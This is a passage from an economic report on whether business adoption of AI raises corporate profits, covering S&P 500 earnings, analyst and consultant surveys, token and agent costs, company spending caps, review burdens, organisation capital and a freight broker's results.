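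The accounts of listed companies show the AI sellers' part of the gains more clearly. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026), Investing.com's account of a note by Goldman Sachs analysts, reports that second-quarter earnings per share for the S&P 500 rose 31% from a year earlier, excluding one-off gains on private investments. AI infrastructure companies, which include chip makers and the largest cloud platforms, increased their earnings by 54% and produced roughly half of the index's growth. These numbers imply that the remaining companies' combined earnings grew by about 22%, which is also fast. Earnings at the median company outside the energy sector grew 14%.

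More than half of the growth may have come from selling AI. Industrial companies have also become more profitable, but Axios' *Big earnings failed to answer the big AI questions* (2026) attributes this largely to the construction of AI data centres. For example, a company can earn more by selling cooling equipment to data centres, even if it doesn't use AI itself.

*A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026) reports that index earnings grew by 50% with the one-off gains included. Amazon alone added more than $50 billion to its profit because its stake in Anthropic rose in value. Such a gain reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn, but doesn't show whether Anthropic's customers make money from its models. The BEA's measure excludes such gains, so they did not produce the national record.

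Before companies reported their third-quarter results, analysts expected earnings to grow by about 29%. Goldman expected AI infrastructure to provide more than half of that growth, and two chip companies, Micron and Nvidia, to provide over a third. According to Carollo and colleagues, prices for the memory chips Micron makes have risen as data centres buy more of them. Part of the profit from selling AI infrastructure is therefore a higher cost for whoever pays for the computing.

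### Margins outside the largest technology companies

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has repeatedly compared the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the rest of the S&P 500, known as the S&P 493. In a June 2026 note (Apollo, 2026), Slok showed that profit margins were rising at the seven and flat at the rest, and saw no sign yet that AI was raising revenue or margins outside the seven.

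In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, Slok (2026) concluded in August that the AI boom was "only showing up in the sellers' margins, not the buyers'." Slok reviewed the sectors outside technology and found margins stuck near 6% in consumer staples and near 8% in consumer discretionary, which covers goods and services that people can put off buying. Health care margins had halved since 2015, and energy and materials margins had lost most of their 2022 and 2023 gains. Slok thought the few real improvements looked like an ordinary cyclical recovery.

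Flat margins are hard to reconcile with the second-quarter results. The data company FactSet (2026) calculated that earnings at the S&P 493 grew by 31.8%, the fastest since late 2021. If their sales had grown by 10%, a margin of 10% would have risen to about 12%. Slok may have used a full year of earnings, which would smooth out one strong quarter, or data from before most companies had reported. A few companies could also account for much of the growth. Two members of the S&P 493, Micron and the oil company Chevron, were among the five largest contributors to the whole index's earnings growth.

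The S&P 493 includes chipmakers such as Micron and companies that sell electrical equipment and software, while the Magnificent Seven use AI heavily in their own work. Comparing the two groups therefore does not cleanly separate AI buyers from AI sellers. Slok's figures for individual sectors are more useful here because they leave technology out.

Even if margins in those sectors really were flat, AI might have kept them from falling. In his June note, Slok partly blames higher borrowing costs for the trouble at financially weaker companies. For a company with debts equal to half its annual revenue, a one-percentage-point rise in its interest rate takes half a percentage point off its margin before tax. A 10% tariff on imports worth 5% of revenue would do the same if the company couldn't pass it on. Either would have cancelled the half-point gain in the example at the start of this report.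 But tariffs can also raise margins by protecting domestic producers from foreign competition, so analysts can't correct for them by adding the same amount back to every company's margin.

A change in sector mix can raise the average profit margin even if no company becomes more profitable. Chris Senyek of Wolfe Research, which sells research to investors, thinks the growing weight of technology and communications companies has helped raise the S&P 500's margin. Suppose technology companies earn a 25% margin and all others earn 10%. If technology's share of total revenue grows from 20% to 25%, the overall margin rises from 13% to 13.75%. This is a reason not to treat the index's high margin as evidence that AI adopters are gaining.

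### Companies that put a number on AI

Some analysts look at individual companies rather than averages. They search, mostly in earnings calls, for companies that say how much AI has earned or saved them. The results depend on what a company must disclose to be counted.

| Analysts | What a company had to disclose | Share of S&P 500, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | A figure for AI's effect on earnings | 2% |
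| 22V Research | A figure for AI's effect on margins | About 5% |
| Goldman Sachs | A figure for AI's effect on one use, such as coding or customer support | 11% |
| Morgan Stanley | Measurable benefits from AI | 25% |

Goldman's counts have barely moved. For the last quarter of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported that 70% of companies had discussed AI on their earnings calls, but only 10% had quantified a specific use of it and 1% had quantified its effect on earnings. Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, found a faster increase. The share of companies that claimed measurable benefits from AI rose from 14% to 25% in a year, according to The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits*, though some of those benefits may be faster work rather than financial gains. Morgan Stanley expects AI adoption to add about one percentage point to net margins through 2027.

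Goldman also checked whether profits grew faster at companies that quantified a productivity gain. Median profit growth was 17% at those companies and 14% at others, according to Zhitong Finance's *Goldman Sachs dissects the Q2 earnings of US stocks* (2026). Goldman called the gap statistically insignificant.

Goldman's test could have detected only a large effect on profit, so its result doesn't show that AI had none. Eleven per cent of the index is about 55 companies. If profit growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across companies, the gap between the medians would need to be around ten points to be distinguishable from chance. Goldman could therefore have missed a 5% rise in profit, like the illustrative firm's, at all 55 companies. The comparison group also includes companies that adopted AI but gave no figures, perhaps because disclosing savings could lead customers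 to ask for lower prices and staff to ask for higher pay.

The 3-point gap would not prove much even if it were significant, because companies are more likely to give a number when they have a success to report.

### A reported gain of 180 basis points

22V Research, which also sells analysis to investors, has published much more favourable figures. 金融界's *AI红利涌向传统行业！* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports 22V's results from August, when almost 90% of the S&P 500 had announced second-quarter earnings. About 25 companies had quantified AI's effect on their margins, and the average gain was 180 basis points. Excluding companies whose figures combined AI with other productivity improvements, the average was 150. For the first quarter, the article reports 17 companies and an average gain of only 20 basis points.

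The apparent jump from 20 to 180 basis points is doubtful because 22V had earlier published a different first-quarter result. In May, DeBusschere, Herlihy and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies with a combined gain of 80 basis points a year in *Quantifying the Margin Boost from AI and the Impact on Fair Value*. Companies that reported later are unlikely to explain the difference, because adding five companies would have lowered a simple average from 80 to 20 only if AI had cut their margins by an average of 124 basis points. 22V probably changed how it selected or weighted the companies, in which case the two quarters may not be comparable.

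DeBusschere and colleagues used a language model to find statements about AI in call transcripts, and assumed that managers were telling the truth. When a company attributed a gain to both AI and general improvements, they assigned all of it to AI "to build the optimistic case."

Some of the statements do not describe a rise in this year's margin. Citizens Financial, a bank, expected AI to be adding about $100 million a year to pre-tax profit by the end of 2026. IBM reported a cumulative saving of $4.5 billion since 2023. ServiceNow, a software company, said productivity gains had let it grow without adding staff, so its saving depends on how many people it would otherwise have hired. IBM and ServiceNow also sell AI products, which gives them a reason to advertise their own results.

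A gain of 180 basis points would be large for a typical company. Goldman estimates that labour costs are about 12% of revenue at S&P 500 companies, so a typical one would need to save 15% of its payroll, after paying for the AI, to gain that much. Industrial companies, where labour costs are 21% of revenue, would need to save about 9%. DeBusschere and colleagues warned that the wider index might not see the same improvement, because the companies in 22V's first-quarter sample had unusually high overheads relative to revenue and few physical assets.

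Even so, DeBusschere extrapolated the August figure to all 500 companies and concluded that the fair value of the index should rise by at least 10%. If the 25 companies had each gained 180 basis points and the other 475 nothing, the average gain would be 9 basis points. That is too small to see in a chart of average margins, so 22V's figure for its 25 companies and Slok's claim about the average could both be right. The true average gain may be higher because some companies benefit without publishing a number, or lower because AI projects have cost others money.

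Managers also have an incentive to credit AI, because investors have rewarded companies that do. In the same August results, executives at 43 companies said AI was already contributing to margins and about 85 said it gave some support, while only three disagreed. These statements are better evidence of how widely managers credit AI than of how much it raises margins, because a manager can honestly credit AI with "some support" for a margin that rose mostly because of higher prices.

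All these analysts work for firms with a commercial interest in how investors see AI. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earn fees from trading and from helping companies raise money. 22V sells research to investors, and Apollo manages private investments that compete with listed shares for investors' money. But the analysts disagree with each other, so a shared bias is unlikely to explain the results.

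### What managers say about productivity

*AI and Productivity* (2026), a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of the US central bank, covers a much larger set of calls, with about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed US companies between 2000 and 2025. The researchers searched for words such as "productive" and "efficiency," and had a language model read each matching sentence together with its neighbours. The model recorded whether the passage involved AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the speaker meant the past, the present or the future. This left about 911,000 sentences that were really about productivity.

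By the end of 2025, roughly 15% of these sentences about productivity mentioned AI, compared with almost none before ChatGPT. About 95% of the AI sentences concerned future gains, compared with around three quarters of the others. Managers were also more positive about AI, describing productivity as increasing in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the others.

The share of sentences about the future was similar in 2023 and 2025. If companies had been turning their early plans into results, they would probably have talked more about gains already made. But the method counts a sentence about a large saving the same as one about a vague hope. The small model the researchers used will also have misclassified some passages. The data end before 2026, when more companies began to give figures, so the pattern may have changed since.

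### Surveys by consultants

Consulting firms have asked executives directly about profit. These firms sell advice on AI and recruit many respondents from their own clients and contacts, so their samples are less reliable than the business panels that central banks use. They ran the best-known surveys in 2025, before the current models were released.

In McKinsey's survey for *The state of AI in 2025*, published that November, 39% of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share below 5%. For a company with a 10% operating margin, 5% of operating profit is half a percentage point of margin. If the 39% had all gained that much and everyone else nothing, the average gain would be about 0.2 points, too small to see in Slok's charts.

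Other consultants asked different questions, which makes their percentages hard to compare:

- **PwC**, in its *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), asked chief executives about revenue and costs over the previous year. For 56%, AI had neither raised revenue nor lowered costs, while 12% reported both.
- **Deloitte**, in *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), found that about two thirds of organisations reported better productivity or efficiency, but only a fifth said AI was already increasing revenue.
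- **Boston Consulting Group (BCG)**, in *The Widening AI Value Gap* (2025), sorted companies by how much value they obtained from AI. It placed 5% in the group that achieved substantial value at scale and 60% in the group with little or none.

The gap between Deloitte's two answers is consistent with AI speeding up work without always making the company more money. PwC's question is probably the most useful because it separates revenue from costs, but a chief executive who reports lower costs may be thinking of a saving in one department that is too small to affect the company's profit. BCG's categories partly reflect its own view of how a company should use AI, so its 5% is not the share of companies whose profits rose.

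The most widely quoted figure is that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers used a small, non-random sample. They reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences.

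The 95% figure is also a misleading summary of the findings. It covers only AI tools built for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. That 5% is a quarter of those that ran a pilot, and the other 95% includes organisations that had never tried such a tool. The figure also leaves out general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organisations had deployed. An organisation could also have saved a modest amount of money without anyone there describing the effect as marked, so the figure cannot show that 95% of companies earned nothing from AI.

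## What does using AI cost a business?

The supplier's bill is small at most companies that pay for AI. In July 2026, the median US adopter in one large payments dataset spent about $12 per employee a month. A few companies spend thousands of dollars per employee, and several well-known ones set limits in 2026. At a typical adopter, staff time spent checking and correcting AI output probably costs more than the AI itself.

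### What an adopter pays for

| Cost | What the money buys | Usual treatment in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | A monthly licence for each user | Expense |
| Tokens | Use of a model, charged by volume | Expense (a direct cost if the model is part of a product the firm sells) |
| Integration | Connecting AI to the firm's other software | Mostly expense; some software development counts as an asset |
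| Data work | Cleaning and organising records so that AI can use them | Mostly expense |
| Training | Courses, and working time spent learning | Expense |
| Checking and correction | Employees' time | Expense, within payroll |
| Security | Access controls and monitoring | Mostly expense |

Suppliers increasingly combine subscriptions with token charges. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which carries out multi-step office tasks, requires a licence starting at $30 a month and charges separately for use, according to 张 in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic has also moved from a flat fee to charging for use, Fortune (2026) reported in May.

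Integration and data work can require a lot of engineering. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company Uber built a gateway that controls which internal systems its AI agents can reach. Agents are programs that work through a task in many steps, using other software. Uber also built a searchable map of its code, data and documents from more than 30 internal systems. In one comparison, an agent with the map found the right data in 38 seconds, while an agent without it searched for 20 minutes and gave a wrong answer. Uber chose the example, so the usual benefit may be smaller, but spending on data can reduce the token bill later.

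Most of these costs reduce profit as soon as the company incurs them. A company spreads the cost of a machine over the years it lasts, but it immediately deducts what it spends on retraining staff or reorganising records. This lowers its margin in the first year, as in the J-curve example.

US accounting rules let a company treat some of the cost of setting up rented software as an asset, but not the cost of training staff to use it. A company that buys its own servers to run AI also records an asset, but most adopters rent.

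Deducting a cost immediately exaggerates the early fall in profit only if the cost has lasting benefits, as training does. A token bill mostly pays for work done that month. If a firm's monthly AI bills keep exceeding the savings they bring, the tool is unprofitable however the firm accounts for it.

### Why bills rise as tokens get cheaper

The average price US businesses pay for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The 41% fall came partly from price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic and partly from customers choosing cheaper models, so the price of any one model probably fell by less. Some businesses told Ramp they now use a standard model by default because it performs well enough for most work.

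A lower token price reduces the bill only if use grows more slowly than the price falls. Fortune (2026) cites a Bain & Company brief that found token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Together, those changes would make the bill 2.75 times as large.

Medisetty breaks Uber's AI spending into six factors that multiply: users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. Moderate growth in several of them therefore raises the total quickly. If a company has twice as many users, each user starts 50% more sessions, and each session uses four times as many tokens, the company uses twelve times as many tokens. The price per token would have to fall by 92% to keep the bill the same.

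Agents increase tokens per session the most. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 50 steps adds 2,000 more. The agent sends the whole history to the model at every step, so it uses 3.45 million input tokens in total, although the history never exceeds 120,000. With 100 steps the total is 11.9 million, so doubling the steps more than triples the use. At $0.68 per million input tokens, the two runs would cost about $2.35 and $8.

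*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight models on real software problems. Agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mainly because of this repeated input. When the same agent tried the same problem four times, the most expensive attempt cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest, and spending more did not reliably produce a better answer. Expensive attempts often involved opening and editing the same files repeatedly. The models also predicted their own costs poorly, and all of them underestimated. Those models are several releases old. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread, of 1.34 times, between repeated runs of identical instructions.

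AI costs are hard to budget for. Among the biggest spenders, they jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four, according to Ramp (2026).

Better models can also increase use. Spending rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, because developers found them more useful and used them more often, according to InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Growth has since slowed. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that business spending on AI reached a new peak in October, but was only 1.65% higher than in September.

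### What businesses actually spend

The best data on AI spending comes from Ramp's records of bills and card payments at more than 70,000 businesses. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions to language models and coding agents, tokens, and rented AI chips, but not staff time. The table uses the July figures from Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and assumes revenue of $200,000 per employee at each firm.

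| Businesses, by AI spending per employee | Per employee, per month | Per employee, per year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $11.95 | $143 | 0.07% |
| Top 10% | $650 | $7,800 | 3.9% |
| Top 1% | $7,400 | $88,800 | 44% |

The median firm's AI bill is too small to affect its margins much. For a firm in the top 10%, the bill could easily cancel the half-point gain in the first worked example. No ordinary company could spend 44% of its revenue on AI tools for its staff, so many firms in the top 1% are probably technology companies that rent chips or build AI into what they sell, or startups that spend investors' money.

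The top 1% figure is also unstable. Ramp later revised it up to $7,976 for July and reported $7,205 for August, when many engineers take holidays. Averages are even less typical of ordinary firms. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026) gives a median monthly token bill of $2,246 per business and an average of $140,842, about 63 times as much.

### Companies that set limits

Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had already used up its 2026 AI budget (Mills, 2026, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*). Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed (Bloomberg, 2026, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*).

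By August, Uber had a more flexible system. Medisetty writes that engineers see the running cost of each session and get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending. They need a manager's approval to move to a higher tier. Agents pass routine parts of a job to cheaper models by default and shorten a session's history once it reaches 400,000 tokens. Uber also pays suppliers to store that history for an hour instead of five minutes. This costs more upfront, but engineers often pause for more than five minutes, and rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price.

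With the model held constant, Uber's cost per 1,000 requests fell by 34% from its peak and its cost per session by 52%. Total AI spending has been roughly stable since April. Weekly requests have grown 9.4-fold since February, but some of that growth came before April, while spending was still rising. These figures cover cost and activity, and don't show that Uber earns more from its agents than it pays for them.

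Walmart used to let staff use Code Puppy, an AI agent it built for tasks such as spreadsheets and presentations, without limit. It now limits each employee to a set number of tokens, according to the Miami Herald's *Walmart caps usage of an AI tool for employees after high demand* (2026). A spokesman said the company wanted staff to use AI in ways that create value and was helping them choose the right tool for each task.

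Other companies have followed. Tesla reportedly planned to limit each employee to $200 a week (PYMNTS, *Tesla Pumps Brakes on In-House AI Usage*, 2026). In November, Apple reduced its employees' AI spending limits (Mullick, *Apple cuts employee AI budgets amid rising costs*, 2026). Salesforce set monthly budgets of $100 to $1,000 for sales, customer success and services staff, depending on role, and a pilot team spent less than its budget (Business of GTM, *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000*, 2026). A company can also charge each department for the AI it uses, so that the manager who decides how to use it also bears the cost. Uber could do this fairly easily because it records spending by user and tool.

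Whether a limit on AI use raises profit depends on which use it stops. Amazon closed an internal ranking of AI use because some staff were inventing tasks to climb it, according to The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026). Stopping that use costs the company nothing. Heavy use can also be worthwhile. In data from the software company Jellyfish, which InternetUA also cites, the developers who used AI most were twice as productive as others and used ten times the resources. If that means $1,000 a month instead of $100, the company gets a second developer's worth of output for an extra $900 a month, which is very cheap. But developers who were already productive may simply use more AI, and extra code may not bring in extra revenue.

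### When an agent's run pays for itself

In an illustrative example, running an AI agent once costs $12 and saves 30 minutes for a worker who costs $100 an hour. Checking the result takes up 15 of those minutes, which leaves 15 minutes, worth $25. If the company puts all of that time to productive use, it gains $13 after paying for the run. If it uses only half, it gains $0.50, and it breaks even at 48%.

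Some runs will fail. Suppose the worker always notices the failure during the check and then does the job by hand. The company still pays for the run and the check, but doesn't save the 30 minutes.

| Failed runs | Cost of a run | Average gain, all freed time used | Average gain, half used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | $13 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $12 | $8 | −$2 |
| 20% | $12 | $3 | −$4.50 |
| 30% | $12 | −$2 | −$7 |
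| None | $6 | $19 | $6.50 |
| None | $24 | $1 | −$11.50 |
| 20% | $6 | $9 | $1.50 |

Halving the token price adds $6 to the gain in every case. If the company uses all the freed time, lowering the failure rate by 12 percentage points also adds $6. A cheaper model can therefore cost more overall if it fails more often. Choosing a model only by token price would be a mistake here, because the worker's 15 minutes of checking cost twice as much as the run.

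The table leaves out the cost of errors that the check misses. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes accounting for these errors by dividing the saving per task by the number of extra errors per task that reach the user. The result is the cost per error at which the tool stops saving money. In the example with no failed runs, suppose one run in a hundred lets through an error that unaided work would have avoided. If the company uses all the freed time, the agent saves money as long as such an error costs less than $1,300. If the company uses half the freed time, the limit is $50.

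Skipping the check would save another $25 per run. If 5% of runs contain an error and the check would catch them all, skipping it is worthwhile only when the average error costs less than $500. That might be true for an internal summary, but probably not for a customer's tax return.

### How much time checking takes

Review can take up most of the time that AI saves. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of AI on professional tasks, found that experts needed an average of 109 minutes, or about $86 of their time, to assess one piece of AI work. Lijo points out that once experts had reviewed every output and redone the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, although OpenAI's announcement of the test described the models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Newer models should fail less often, but Lijo calculates that even a model that never failed would make the work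 at most 3.6 times as fast if experts still spent as long on review.

A tool can reduce the cost of checking its output by giving reviewers a reason to skip some of it. *The Checking Problem* (2026) examined AI for regulated firms. With a plain tool, reviewers had to check everything because they could not tell which answers were doubtful. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, they needed to check 49% of the output. Having the AI verify its own work lowered this to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and pushed errors above the permitted level.

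Surveys give a rough idea of how much time ordinary employees spend on this:

- In Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI*, rework offset 37% of the time that employees saved with AI, or about 1.5 weeks per employee a year.
- Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports a June 2026 survey in which users saved about 11 hours a week and spent more than six on checking, fixing and rerunning AI output. If they had not already deducted those hours, the net saving was less than five.
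- Mousicos (2026), in *Survey*, found that small and medium businesses spent 26% of their AI time on reworking its output. Those that spent the most time on rework were more likely to report large gains.

Workday's percentage is a share of time saved, while the 26% is a share of time spent using AI. Workday also sells software to employers, and few people can accurately recall how long they spent on corrections. Still, 1.5 weeks is about 60 hours, which at $40 an hour costs $2,400 a year, or 17 times the median adopter's AI bill in Ramp's data. Businesses would bear some of this cost without AI, because people's own drafts need checking too.

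Errors that escape review create work for someone else. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this can slow a workflow even when each task gets faster. Suppose an employee receives five requests an hour and spends 10 minutes on each, which fills 50 minutes of the hour. AI cuts the time to 8 minutes, but one request in ten comes back and takes 30 minutes to fix. The average rises to 11 minutes per request, so the employee is busy for 55 minutes of the hour. In the simplest queueing model, the average request then waits about two hours before work on it begins, up from 50 minutes.

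People still seem to supervise most business use of AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that token use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as other company spending does. If agents mostly worked alone, token use should be more even across the week. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some unattended agents also follow office hours. At Uber, for instance, agents automatically review the code that engineers submit, so they have less to do when the engineers aren't working.

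## Why do some adopters gain more than others?

Two firms can buy the same AI tools at similar cost and get very different results. The leading explanation is that firms gain more from AI when they change their processes, data and jobs around it. There is decent evidence that firms which do this become more productive, but much less evidence that they earn more. At companies that report success with AI, other causes often account for much of the rise in profit.

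### Reorganising around the tool

The explanation comes from research on computers. In a 2002 study of about 300 large US firms, the economists Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that computers contributed more to productivity at firms that had also organised staff in teams and given them more authority to make decisions. Economists call such investments complements, because each is worth more in combination with the other.

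The legal department described earlier works this way. Faster drafting raised its output from ten contracts a week to about 13, but only when staff also moved from drafting to checking. Without AI, the same move would have cut output to fewer than seven, because too few people would have been drafting. A manager who tried either change alone would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a bottleneck of this kind in records of 300 million work events, such as code updates and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to software output. Code review was the constraint at firms with AI agents, where reviews took longer and a larger share of updates needed revision. Such a firm would probably gain more from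 changing how it reviews code than from buying more agents.

The startup trial offers the best causal evidence for the hypothesis, because startups that studied how other firms had reorganised earned more revenue with the same tools. Most established companies have not got that far. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports executives saying that businesses have given workers AI tools but mostly haven't worked out what to do next.

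### Organisation capital at US public companies

Organisation capital is durable knowledge built into one firm's systems, data and ways of working. An insurer builds it by turning its experts' judgement about claims into a system that all its staff use, but not just by subscribing to a chatbot.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, tested whether AI raises productivity by helping firms build this kind of knowledge. They measured each public company's AI investment by the share of its workers with AI skills, from older machine learning to generative AI and agents. They then used workers' job descriptions to identify the jobs that build organisation capital.

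*Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026), a summary for a US technology think tank, reports that when a firm's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, its sales per worker grew by 6.2 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024. Its total factor productivity grew by 7.5 points more. Both gains are roughly one extra point a year. The larger figure for total factor productivity suggests that the gain did not come from giving each worker more equipment, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

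About 58% of AI jobs build organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs, and Babina and colleagues trace the productivity gains to the AI jobs that do. This supports the hypothesis better than a simple link between AI and productivity would, because if productive firms just had more money to spend on AI specialists, it is not obvious why only one type would matter.

Over the decade before 2018, AI investment had no such link with productivity. Using a similar measure, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI grew faster in both sales and employment, so their sales per worker did not necessarily rise. The newer paper's explanation is that firms acquire organisation capital through learning by doing, so the benefits arrive years after the hiring, much as in the J-curve. The share of AI jobs that build organisation capital also rose, from about half in 2010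 to nearly two thirds in 2024.

That change in jobs is probably too small to be the main reason. If the productivity gain rose in proportion to the share of AI jobs that build organisation capital, it would have grown by about a third, but it rose from nothing to six points. Delay could explain more of the rise, and so could better technology, since a specialist hired in 2012 had much weaker models to work with.

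According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and industry or pandemic shocks do not explain the results. But the results are still correlations. For example, an unusually good new management team might hire AI specialists and fix the company's supply chain in the same year.

These results measure productivity, not profit. Suppose the illustrative firm, with revenue of 100, payroll of 40 and other costs of 50, sells 6.2% more with the same number of staff, and its other costs grow in line with sales. Its operating margin rises from 10% to about 12.3% if pay stays the same, but remains at 10% if pay per worker also rises by 6.2%. AI specialists are expensive, so a firm that raises productivity by hiring them could easily end up with a margin closer to 10%.

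The findings may not apply to a firm that only rents AI. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a summary of the research, Babina writes that AI seems to create the most value when firms build reusable capabilities instead of automating single tasks. A review paper of the same title, Babina (2026), warns that measures of AI capture different things, including whether a firm builds or outsources its AI capability. Counting AI-skilled employees captures in-house capability much better than outsourced capability.

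Babina also reports that the gains were especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found in British data that good management practices are more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies. Firms that set targets well and firms that decentralise product development were more likely to use AI. These findings could both be right, because well-run firms may find AI easier to adopt, while firms with less organisation capital have more to gain if they manage to build it.

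AI can also disrupt a firm's existing routines. McElheran et al. (2025), an earlier version of the US factory study, links about a third of the productivity losses at older plants to a decline in structured management practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets.

### Does heavy spending cause growth?

If reorganisation matters, firms that use AI seriously should pull ahead of firms that only try it. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens looked for this pattern in 21,559 US firms in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). They combined Ramp's payment records with staff numbers from Revelio Labs, a company that builds workforce data from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. The researchers ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those months and called the top third heavy spenders.

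| | Never adopted | Lower spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff before adoption | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median staff growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated effect on staff numbers over two years | – | −0.6%, not significant | +10.2% |

The study measures employment, which is a cost, and has no data on profit or even sales. But small firms seldom keep hiring unless they are growing or have investors' money, so the result would be interesting if AI had caused it.

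Heavy spenders were already growing fastest, so Kharazian and colleagues compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. This is much better than comparing them with firms that never adopted, but it doesn't fully work for heavy spenders. In 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, their staff numbers already differed significantly from those of later adopters. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month in twenty.

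It is also hard to see how such low spending on AI could have caused so much growth, a doubt that *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) raises. A heavy spender with 27 employees paid about $900 a month for AI, or $10,800 a year. Growing by 10.2% meant hiring nearly three more people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at the group's average salary. The AI would have to support a payroll increase more than 30 times its own cost. Firms may have increased their AI spending later, but $34 per employee a month is low for a "heavy" spender, at little more than the price of one Microsoft Copilot licence.

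A simpler explanation is that something else, such as new funding, caused both the spending and the hiring. About 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. A startup that has just raised money can buy AI tools and start recruiting in the same month. Comparing it with a startup that raises money and buys AI a year later would make AI look like the cause, even if both had grown at the same rate until then.

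The study's measure of intensity could add to the problem. It divides AI spending by the number of staff in the month before adoption. If that count is temporarily low, or Revelio has missed some recent hires, the firm is more likely to be placed in the heavy group and then appear to grow.

The best evidence for a real effect comes from the information sector, which includes software and media firms and was the only sector with a significant gain. Heavy spenders there grew by about 13%, with no significant differences before adoption. An effect is more plausible at software firms because AI does a lot of their core work, but many of them raise venture capital, which could also explain the growth.

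Heavy spending probably follows or accompanies growth more than it causes growth. The startup trial also suggests this, because revenue rose without more demand for staff, although that trial was much shorter.

### What four companies' results show

22V's count of companies that quantify AI's effect on margins includes firms from several ordinary industries. Judging their claims requires separating AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

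**C.H. Robinson**, a US freight broker, gives the most detail. It pays most of its revenue to the trucking companies, shipping lines and airlines that carry its customers' goods. It reports its margin as a share of adjusted gross profit, roughly what remains after those payments, so its margins look much higher than they would as a share of revenue.

C.H. Robinson (2025) reported that this margin was 31.3% in the third quarter of 2025, up 6.8 percentage points from a year earlier. But the earlier quarter included a $57 million loss on the sale of its European trucking business. Without that loss, the earlier margin would have been about 32.2%, so there was no real increase. Holding the margin roughly level was still an achievement, because the 2025 quarter included some redundancy costs and weak freight markets had reduced gross profit.

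The North American trucking division is a cleaner test because the European sale did not affect it. Its operating profit rose by $24 million, to $173 million, while freight volume rose by 3% and average staff numbers fell by 7.3%. The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the increase:

- About $4 million came from higher volume, if costs would normally have risen in proportion.
- About $11 million came from earning more gross profit per shipment.
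- About $9 million came from lower operating costs per shipment.

AI could have contributed to the last two, since software can help a broker set prices as well as handle orders. The $9 million most resembles a productivity gain and equals 0.3% of the division's revenue, but it also includes the effects of layoffs and of the company's "lean" programme, a management method for removing wasted work. Operating expenses fell by only 0.2% despite the smaller workforce, partly because bonuses and other incentive pay rose.

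The division that arranges international freight shows how much the business cycle matters. Its productivity rose more than 55% between the end of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, but its operating profit fell 44% in a year, mainly because gross profit per ocean shipment fell 27.5%.

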